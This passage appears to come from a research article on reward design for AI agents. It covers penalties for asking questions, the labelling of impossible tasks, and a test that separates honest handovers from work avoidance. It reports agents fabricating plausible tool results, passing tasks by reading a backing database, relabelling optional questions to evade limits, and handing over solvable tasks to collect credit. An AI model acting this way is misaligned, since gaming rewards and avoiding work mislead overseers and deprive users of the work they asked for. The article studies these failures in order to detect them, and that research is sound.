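
A high penalty for interrupting can suppress questions that an agent needs to ask. In another of their examples, an agent with no other work left asks immediately if the penalty for an interruption is up to 1.5 times the penalty for a period of delay. At 8 times, it asks only after three failed searches, and at 60 times, only after six. Those choices are right if the penalties are accurate, but if a developer exaggerates the interruption penalty to keep the agent quiet, the added delay is wasted time.

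A penalty for asking is more likely to stop useful questions when the reward leaves out the harm from a wrong guess. Suppose an agent can't complete a task involving customer records without asking a question, and that success earns 1 point and a wrong guess loses 5. If the answer raises the chance of success to 0.9, the attempt is worth 0.4 points on average, which is 5.4 more than guessing. Under a reward that counts only successes, the same answer is worth only 0.9 points, so a penalty of 1 point per question would stop the agent from asking.

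Rewards should not discourage questions that the agent is required to ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits only optional questions, so steps that the policy requires, such as verifying a customer's identity or getting confirmation before a consequential action, do not count towards the limit. The exemption needs a fixed list of required steps that the agent cannot extend. Otherwise, the agent could relabel any optional question as a required one.

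### Tasks that nobody can classify

Repeated failure is weak evidence that a training task is impossible. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail 16 times in a row about 19% of the time. A developer who labelled the task impossible after those failures would reward the agent for giving up on something it could learn.

Labels can also be wrong when the developer has built the task. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on training a 35-billion-parameter office agent, found that some synthetic tasks called for tools the agent did not have, such as an image service with no working connection, so agents could earn reward for making up plausible results. The opposite error occurred in a task that was impossible with the intended tool, but that an agent could pass by reading the database behind the service. Removing a tool therefore does not guarantee that a task is impossible,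 and a success may be a sign of cheating.

For doubtful tasks, the developer can separate two claims that an agent may make when it hands over a task. Peng and colleagues give their model one tag for "unsolvable" and another for "beyond capacity". Only the first requires the developer to know whether a solution exists. The developer can check the second against the agent's own success rate, measured when it cannot refuse. The developer could give a small reward for accurately admitting a limit and a larger one for a diagnosis that someone has reproduced. People could investigate a random sample of the remaining cases, which would also show how often the labels are wrong.

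### A check for any design

Average reward does not show whether an agent has learned to ask well or to avoid work. A developer could test this by changing the size of the incentive to ask and comparing how often the agent hands over solvable and unsolvable tasks.

The test set should contain solvable tasks from easy to very hard, with an unsolvable version of each. The developer first measures the agent's success rate on the solvable tasks with no option to hand over. The developer then trains copies of the same model with different incentives, for example safe credits of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and records what share of each group of tasks the copies hand over. Each setting needs more than one run, since Rajput and Vogelstein's two runs with a limit of 0.5 differed by almost four points in accuracy.

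In the ten-task example, the agent hands over the unsolvable tasks whether the credit is 0.2 or 0.4. Raising the credit from 0.2 to 0.4 increases handovers of solvable tasks from none to three in eight, so all of the additional handovers are avoidance.

Liang and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison when they varied the penalty for needless abstention. The figures are percentages.

| Penalty | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Right, answerable |
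|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
| 0.5 | 63.9 | 22.8 | 57.1 |
| 1 | 68.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |

The model with no penalty and the one with the largest penalty were about equally good at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Their *d′* values, which measure how well abstentions separate the two groups, were 1.28 and 1.30 respectively. The model with no penalty did best on unanswerable questions because it abstained more readily. If one question in ten were unanswerable, removing the penalty of 1 would add about 1.4 correct abstentions and 14 needless ones per hundred questions.

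Developers should also plot how often an agent hands over solvable tasks against its success rate on them, much as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju plotted escalation against accuracy. When failures do little harm, as in the ten-task example, the agent should hand over few tasks on which its success rate is above 0.17. If it still hands over many tasks with success rates up to 0.4, and that cutoff moves when the credit changes, the agent is following the credit rather than the users' interests.

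The check would be harder to pass by luck if it included natural faults as well as planted ones and reported high-harm tasks separately, since their results could be lost in an average. For agents that keep the task after asking, it should also count a request for the whole solution as a handover and record the minutes the person spent on every answer.

Outside researchers usually cannot retrain a commercial model, but they could vary the credit that the prompt promises for a handover. This would measure how the model responds to a promised reward, which may differ from what it would learn from receiving that reward in training.
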